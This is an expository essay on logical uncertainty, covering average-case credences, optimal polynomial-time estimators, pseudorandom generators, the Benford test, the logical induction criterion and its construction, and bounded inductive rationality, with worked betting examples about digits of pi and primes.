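For any single question, the best credence is the truth value. The trillionth prime ends in 3, so an agent certain of this gets a Brier penalty of 0, while one with a credence of one in four gets 0.5625, even if the first agent guessed and the second reasoned well. MacFie therefore rates methods of assigning credences over a large class of questions instead of single answers.

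### Worst cases and averages

We could rate a method for answering the questions "Is the n-th decimal of pi a 7?" by the largest penalty it gets for any n. A method that always answers 0.1 gets 0.81, because some of the digits are 7s, while one that always answers 0.5 gets only 0.25. To get less than 0.25, a method would have to assign a credence above 0.5 to every true claim and below 0.5 to every false one, so anybody could work out the right answers from its credences. By this measure, then, a method can't do better than always answering 0.5 unless it can solve the problem exactly.

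This is useless advice for a bettor, as the robot that priced all ten digits at one half has already shown.

Average penalties give a more sensible verdict. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, always answering 0.1 costs

$$0.1 \times 0.81 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.09$$

on average, against 0.25 for always answering one half. But with unlimited computing, the winner is simply the method that works out every answer and pays nothing. MacFie therefore fixes a limit, such as polynomial time, and looks for the lowest average penalty among the methods that stay within it. A more generous limit may have a different winner. In his scheme, a credence depends on the available computing power in the way that an ordinary probability depends on the evidence.

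An average also needs a distribution over questions. For professional mathematics, MacFie suggests the questions that come up in practice, so that the agent is betting "against nature". An opponent who chooses the questions is more dangerous. MacFie cites a theorem of Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma about deciding whether a formula built from letters, "and", "or" and "not" can be made true by assigning true or false to each letter. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method can decide this for every formula. If they are right, then for any polynomial-time method of pricing these questions, some polynomial-time trader wins more than a fixed sum at infinitely many formula lengths. A pricing method can be excellent on average and still misprice questions that a fast opponent can find.

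### The best that a fast method can do

Kosoy and Appel developed the average-case approach in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016). Let x be a random question of size n, and let f(x) be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. A polynomial-time method P is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time method Q,

$$E\big[(P(x)-f(x))^2\big] \leq E\big[(Q(x)-f(x))^2\big] + \varepsilon(n),$$

where the allowance ε(n) shrinks towards zero as the questions get longer. P may still be wrong very often. The definition requires only that no other fast method has a noticeably lower average error.

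A short calculation connects this to betting. Suppose an opponent looks at each question, quickly computes a number S(x) between −1 and 1, and buys that many $1 tickets at the price P(x), where a negative number means selling. The opponent's average gain is

$$g = E\big[S(x)\,(f(x)-P(x))\big].$$

If g is positive, the agent can improve its prices by copying the opponent a little, and charging P + gS instead of P. The new average squared error is

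$$E\big[(P-f)^2\big] - 2g^2 + g^2E\big[S^2\big],$$

which is lower than the old one by at least g². The new method is also fast, since it only runs two fast methods and adds the results. So if P was already optimal, g² can't be larger than ε(n), and the opponent's average gain must be close to zero.

For example, an agent that gives every number near 10<sup>100</sup> a 1/230 chance of being prime, and bets at those odds, will lose money to an opponent who sells it tickets on the even numbers. Half the numbers are even, so the opponent makes an average of 1/460 of a dollar per question. The agent can prevent this by checking the last digit, but then another opponent can profit from multiples of 3, and so on. For primes, this process ends with the agent knowing all the answers, because fast tests exist. On a problem with no fast solution, it would end with credences between 0 and 1 that no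 fast opponent could profitably correct. Kosoy and Appel show that such estimators share many properties with ordinary probabilities.

### Coin tosses made by a program

Cryptography provides the strongest case for treating a determined output as a coin toss. A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string. Cryptographers consider it secure if no polynomial-time method that sees the output so far can predict the next bit noticeably better than a coin toss. This means that as the seed length n grows, any such method's advantage over one half must eventually fall below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on for every power of n.

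Suppose the seed has 256 bits and an observer has seen the first 1,000 bits of output. A wrong seed has a chance of about 1 in 2<sup>1000</sup> of producing the same bits, and there are only 2<sup>256</sup> seeds, so almost certainly only the right one fits. The observer also knows the program, so she has all the evidence she needs to work out the next bit, and her uncertainty about it is logical. But trying every seed would take her over 10<sup>51</sup> years at a billion billion seeds a second, and if the generator is secure, no shortcut will help her much.

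If she prices "the next bit is 1" at 50 cents, a fast opponent without the seed can expect to gain almost nothing. If she prices it at 60 cents, the opponent can sell her tickets for an average profit of about 10 cents each. So 50 cents is the right price for her, even though the seed already determines the bit.

Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, and a proof would show that P is not equal to NP, which remains unproven. The guarantee also holds only on average over random seeds. For any particular seed, a program with the right bit written into it would win every time, which is the same point MacFie makes about single questions.

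### The first digits of enormous powers

A constant such as pi has no seed, so we can only average over a sequence of questions. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a sequence about numbers that grow extraordinarily fast. The first is 3<sup>3</sup>, or 27. The second is 3<sup>27</sup>, or 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of 3s with 7,625,597,484,987 levels, each the exponent of the one below. In arrow notation the n-th number is 3 ↑<sup>n</sup> 3, and the n-th sentence states that this number's first digit is a 1. The first two numbers begin with 2 and 7. Garrabrant and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever know the first digit of the third.

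A good guess is still possible, because every number in the sequence is a power of 3. A power 3<sup>k</sup> begins with a 1 when the fractional part of its base-10 logarithm, k × log<sub>10</sub> 3, is less than log<sub>10</sub> 2. Since log<sub>10</sub> 3 is irrational, these fractional parts spread evenly between 0 and 1 as k increases. The share of powers of 3 that begin with a 1 is therefore

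$$\log_{10} 2 \approx 0.301.$$

This is a case of Benford's law, by which 1 is the most common first digit in many collections of numbers. Among the first twenty powers of 3, six begin with 1.

A method passes the Benford test if its credence in the n-th sentence approaches log<sub>10</sub> 2, about 0.301, as n grows. This is the right limit only if the numbers in the sequence begin with a 1 as often as other powers of 3 do, and no quick calculation can identify which of them are more likely to begin with a 1. If every even-numbered sentence were true, for example, an agent should notice the pattern and stop assigning 0.301 to every sentence. Nobody has proved either assumption, although both seem likely.

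A program could pass by printing 0.301 every time, so Garrabrant and colleagues also define a general test. They call a set of sentences an irreducible pattern with probability p if a program can recognize its members within a time limit and no program can quickly select a part of it with a different frequency of truth. More exactly, there must be a constant c such that, if a program W selects sentences from the set, the fraction r of the first m selected that are true always satisfies

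$$|r-p| < \frac{c\,K(W)\sqrt{\log\log m}}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

K(W) is the length of the program in bits. Longer programs get more leeway because there are so many of them that some will select an unusual run by luck. Apart from the factor cK(W), the permitted deviation is about 0.015 for 10,000 sentences and 0.0016 for a million, roughly what a biased coin would need. To pass the general test, a method's credences must approach p on every irreducible pattern, without the method being told which patterns exist.

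The algorithm sets odds on a sentence by searching for a reference class. It looks for a short program that selects the sentence along with others the algorithm has already settled, then checks whether any further program can split that class into parts with different frequencies of true sentences. If none can, the frequency in the whole class gives good odds. The reference-class problem then has a definite answer, which is to use a simple class that no quick test can usefully divide.

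The search is far too slow for practical use. The time it needs for the N-th sentence can grow as fast as N<sup>4</sup>T(N) log T(N), where T(N) is the time limit for a single program. The search also doesn't enforce consistency between the credences in different sentences.

### A market in sentences

In their work on logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues imagine an agent that publishes a list of prices for sentences every day. The price of a sentence is the agent's credence in it, and a share in the sentence is worth $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false. A slow theorem prover, which they call a deductive process, adds to a public list of proved sentences. The agent's task is to find good prices before the proofs arrive.

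Traders try to profit from the agent's mistakes. Each day a trader can buy or sell any number of shares at the published prices. If φ<sub>1</sub> to φ<sub>k</sub> are the sentences it trades on day n, P<sub>n</sub> gives their prices and ξ<sub>i</sub> is the number of shares it buys in φ<sub>i</sub>, its trade is

$$T_n = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \xi_i\,\big(\varphi_i - P_n(\varphi_i)\big).$$

Each term means "receive a share and pay its price". In one of their examples, the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. A trader who thinks the market is too sure of the conjecture buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" and sells three of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" and one of the conjecture, for a net cost of $2.47. The trader ends up 53 cents ahead if the conjecture is true and $1.53 ahead if it is false.

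A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The program can therefore run for longer each day, but only within that polynomial bound.

The number of shares that a trader buys must also vary continuously with the prices. Without this rule, some sentences could have no stable price. Suppose a sentence states that its own price today is below 50 cents. The sentence is true at 49 cents, so traders should buy it, but false at 50 cents, so they should sell. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price. If its orders vary continuously, there is a price between those where it buys and those where it sells at which it does neither.

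### What is a share worth before anyone settles it?

A trader may hold shares in sentences that the theorem prover won't prove or disprove for a million days, or ever. Garrabrant and colleagues value these holdings in every world that is still plausible. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence, and it is plausible on day n if it agrees with everything proved by then and with the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not". Many plausible worlds are mathematically impossible, but no proof has ruled them out so far. This is close to Hacking's proposal, in which the list of possible cases shrinks as the agent reasons.

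Suppose a trader buys ten shares in one sentence at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. At first, both sentences are false in some plausible worlds, so the trader might have lost the full $5. Then the theorem prover shows that at least one of the sentences is true. The shares are now worth at least $10 in every remaining world, so the trader is at least $5 ahead. This holds even if neither sentence has a proof or a refutation, in which case a market that paid out only on proofs would never reward the trader.

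With W(T<sub>i</sub>) for the value of the trade T<sub>i</sub> in world W, the trader's possible net worth over all time is the set

$$\Big\{\,W\Big(\sum_{i\leq n} T_i\Big) : n \geq 1,\ W \text{ plausible on day } n\Big\}.$$

The trader exploits the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound, meaning that the trader's possible losses never exceed a fixed sum while its possible winnings grow without end. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion is called a logical inductor.

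A trader can exploit a market without ever collecting any money, because exploitation depends on possible winnings. Suppose the theorem prover will never refute a sentence, but the sentence's price falls towards zero anyway. A trader with one dollar buys a share when the price drops below 50 cents, another when it drops below 25 cents, and so on. It never spends more than its dollar, and there is always a plausible world in which every share pays, so its possible winnings grow without limit. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so its price for a sentence can approach zero only if the theory refutes the sentence.

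### The right price for a 7

Garrabrant and colleagues consider a sequence of sentences, each claiming that a particular decimal digit of pi is a 7. A trader would have time to compute the n-th digit by day n, so the n-th sentence is instead about a digit whose position is given by the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is too large to write out in full.

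Suppose that on day n the market keeps pricing the n-th sentence at 6 cents. A trader buys one share, waits until the theorem prover settles it, buys a share in that day's sentence, and continues in this way. If a tenth of the digits it bets on are 7s, its average gain per share is

$$0.1 \times 0.94 - 0.9 \times 0.06 = 0.04.$$

After 1,000 shares, the trader has paid $60 and collected about $100. It will have bad runs, such as fifty shares in a row that pay nothing and cost it $3. But its winnings eventually outgrow these losses, so there is a limit to how far behind it can fall. It also never holds more than one unsettled share, which adds at most 6 cents to its possible losses. The trader therefore exploits the market, so a logical inductor can't keep the price this low. If the price stayed at 15 cents, another trader could sell shares and make an average of 5 cents on each.

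Waiting is essential to this strategy. A trader that bought a share every day might hold 1,000 unsettled shares on day 1,000, and in some plausible world all of them would be worthless. Its possible loss would be $60 and could go on growing, so it might not count as exploiting the market even though it made the same average profit per share. (A real strategy also has to satisfy the continuity rule, for example by buying nothing at 9 cents and gradually increasing its order to a full share at 8 cents.)

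The trader's profit depends on 7s being as common among the digits it bets on as among the rest. If they weren't, and some fast rule could pick out the places where 7s were more common, the right price would be different in those places. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore call a sequence of sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if every infinite selection from it that a fast program can make, even with the help of the market's prices, has a frequency of truth of p. They prove that for such a sequence

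$$P_n(\varphi_n) - p \to 0.$$

If 7s at these positions are pseudorandom with frequency one in ten, the price of the n-th sentence on day n approaches 10 cents. A logical inductor learns this price because traders would profit from any other. The theorem doesn't assume, as the principle of insufficient reason does, that the agent should treat the ten digits alike. Each sentence's price still goes to $0 or $1 once the theorem prover reaches it.

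A good price can have a poor track record in the meantime. In another example, the sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sentences in each cluster are all true or all false, depending on whether one remote digit is even. An agent that can't predict the digits should price every sentence at 50 cents. After the hundred-sentence cluster, however, either more than 90% of the sentences so far are true or more than 90% are false. Anyone who judged the agent by how many of its 50-cent shares had paid out would call it badly calibrated on nearly every day. Garrabrant and colleagues handle this case by judging the frequency of true sentences only on selections spread out enough for earlier answers to come in before later bets.

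### Patterns that run ahead of the proofs

Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers every input. One can prove it for any particular input by running the program, but the runs quickly get longer. If the first run takes a day and each later run takes ten times as long as the one before, the twentieth takes 10<sup>19</sup> days.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor, like an inductively coherent approximation, learns to price theorems near $1 without waiting for their proofs. For any list of theorems that can be written quickly, its price for the n-th theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows. Otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy a share for less than 95 cents and wait for the proof before buying another. It would make at least 5 cents each time and never have more than 95 cents at risk. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician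 G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose unproved formulas often turned out to be right.

The prices of "it prints 0", "it prints 1" and "it prints 2" must also eventually add up to nearly $1, as inductive coherence already required. But a logical inductor learns many other relations between claims. If this program always prints 0 when another program prints an error message, the price of "it prints 0" will eventually be at least as high as the price of "the other program prints an error message".

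The market eventually prices each new instance near $1, but the price of the general law, "it prints 0, 1 or 2 on every input", stays below $1 forever if the theory can't prove it. This follows from applying the argument about the sinking price to the law's negation. An agent can therefore be almost certain of the next case and remain noticeably less sure of the law.

Each sentence's price also eventually settles. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40 and sell at 60, making 20 cents each time. This is an improvement on starting with a prior over mathematics and applying Bayes' rule to each new proof. According to *Embedded Agency*, the beliefs of an agent that does this can swing wildly as proofs accumulate, because no computable prior contains a hypothesis consistent with all of them.

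### How to build a logical inductor

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for any deductive process by describing a program that computes one. The program has two main parts, a market maker that sets prices and a trading firm designed to profit from them.

Given one trader's strategy, the market maker looks for prices at which the trader can't gain much. It raises the price of anything the trader wants to buy and lowers the price of anything it wants to sell. Because the orders change continuously with the prices, there is some set of prices at which this process stops. At those prices the trader either does nothing, buys at $1 or sells at $0, and none of these can make money. The program can only find such prices approximately, so on day n it allows a gain of at most 1/2<sup>n</sup> of a dollar in any world. Over all the days, the trader's gains add up to less than

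$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = 1 \text{ dollar}.$$

This takes care of one trader, but there are infinitely many. The trading firm combines them into a single one:

1. It lists every efficiently computable trader, by pairing each program with each polynomial time limit and cutting off any program that runs over.
2. It gives each trader a series of budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any order that could lose more than the budget.
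3. It multiplies the orders of trader k with budget b by 2<sup>−k−b</sup> and adds them all up.

With these weights, the firm can never lose more than $2 in total. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the firm would receive a small fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited winnings and so exploit the market too. But the market maker sets its prices against the firm's combined orders, so the firm's gains always stay below $1. Therefore no trader on the list exploits the market.

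A small example shows where the prices come from. Suppose one trader thinks a share is worth 10 cents and another thinks 30 cents, each orders shares in proportion to the difference between its own figure and the price p, and their weights are ½ and ¼. Their orders cancel when

$$\tfrac12(0.10-p) + \tfrac14(0.30-p) = 0,$$

which gives a price of about 16.7 cents. If the second trader keeps losing money, its budget runs down, its orders shrink and the price moves towards 10 cents. The market's opinion is a kind of average in which the traders who have lost their money have little influence.

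### From sure loss to unlimited gain

A price of 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the sixth decimal of pi is 2 is incoherent by de Finetti's test, even if no opponent could find the winning bet. Under the logical induction criterion, the opponent has to find its bets with a fast program and turn a limited risk into unlimited gain. A trader with the digit written into its program would make 90 cents a share at that price. But the market can lose 90 cents, or $9,000, and still meet the criterion, as long as it eventually corrects the price.

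Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, present this as a weakened version of the traditional rule against Dutch books. It still constrains how prices fit together. Once the theorem prover has shown that exactly one of the ten digits is right, a trader could sell bets on all ten at 12 cents each and profit without risk, day after day, so the prices must come to add up to $1.

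The new criterion also covers opponents who have done more calculation than the agent. Over a long sequence of questions, the agent should match any opponent whose calculations take polynomial time, but it may lose to one who needs longer. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that polynomial time isn't essential to the definition, so one could hold the agent to a different standard. But no such standard determines which calculations an agent can be excused for not doing on one question. The trillionth prime, for example, is a fixed number, so even a fast trader can have it written into its program.

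### Can the criterion help with tonight's bet?

These theorems give little direct help to someone who has to bet tonight, because they guarantee good prices eventually but set no date for them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if one changes its prices on any finite number of days. In their example, every sentence has a price of zero on day 23. If the robot has to name its digit on day 23, it can offer 99 cents for a ticket on 2 and still meet the criterion.

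The trader that bought underpriced 7s has the same problem, because its unlimited profits depend on unlimited time. It needs a proof about one remote digit before it buys the next share, and after the first few sentences each proof would take far longer than the age of the universe.

Asymptotic guarantees are common in computer science. The distinction between polynomial and exponential time has proved a useful guide in practice, even though a polynomial-time method can be hopelessly slow on every input anyone will ever give it. But programmers can run an ordinary algorithm to see how well it works, and the known logical induction algorithm is too slow for that. To check one list of candidate prices for a hundred sentences, the market maker may have to consider 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>) combinations of true and false, and it searches through candidate lists by brute force. Garrabrant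 and colleagues call the result theoretically interesting "but ultimately impractical".

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that people have wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty, and show that theirs has the first twelve. The properties it lacks include running efficiently and concentrating on the questions that matter for a decision. A logical inductor spreads its effort over every sentence in the language, and doesn't prioritize the one simulation result an engineer needs before tomorrow. They add that the way it updates its beliefs is "not very transparent". If the price of "the bridge will hold" fell from 99 to 97 cents overnight, the engineer might not be able to find out why.

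She can still use the idea behind the criterion by asking whether some quick calculation would let an opponent profit from her odds. This would let her spot the mistake if a robot offered 10 cents for a ticket that pays only if a large prime ends in an even digit. The check is sensible, but passing it only shows that she hasn't thought of a profitable calculation yet.

### Judging the decisions instead of the prices

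Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer take a more direct approach to decisions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces an endless series of choices, which may include bets on remote digits of pi. Each time, it picks an option and states how much reward it expects, without needing a credence in any sentence.

Hypotheses take the place of traders in this theory. They are fast programs that recommend an option and promise a certain reward. The agent must not overestimate its own rewards in the long run. It must also test any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, by following its advice from time to time and recording the results. The agent may dismiss the hypothesis only if the total shortfall between the promised rewards and the rewards received in these tests keeps growing.

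Suppose the agent can repeatedly choose between 5 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if a remote digit of pi is a 7. It always takes the 5 cents, and expects 5 cents. One hypothesis recommends the ticket and predicts an average reward of at least 9 cents. When the agent tests this advice, the tickets pay 10 cents on average, so it has no grounds for dismissing the hypothesis. The agent must raise its expectations to about 9 cents or more, and since it may not overestimate its rewards, it has to start taking the tickets. Another hypothesis predicts at least 30 cents from the same tickets. The agent can ignore this one because the tickets pay about 20 cents less than predicted per test. The agent therefore learns to value a pseudorandom bet at its average payoff, as a logical inductor does, but it learns this through the choices it makes.

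This answers the complaint that a theory of credences gives an agent no way to act. It is also much less demanding than a logical inductor, because the agent needs to evaluate only the choices in front of it, not every sentence of arithmetic. But its guarantees also hold only in the long run, and the agent has to learn by acting on advice that it doesn't yet trust, whereas a wrong price in a market can be discovered by waiting for a proof. Acting on untrusted advice is reasonable when a bad test costs 5 cents, but the engineer can't test a hypothesis that recommends approving every bridge by approving a few and waiting to see whether they collapse.
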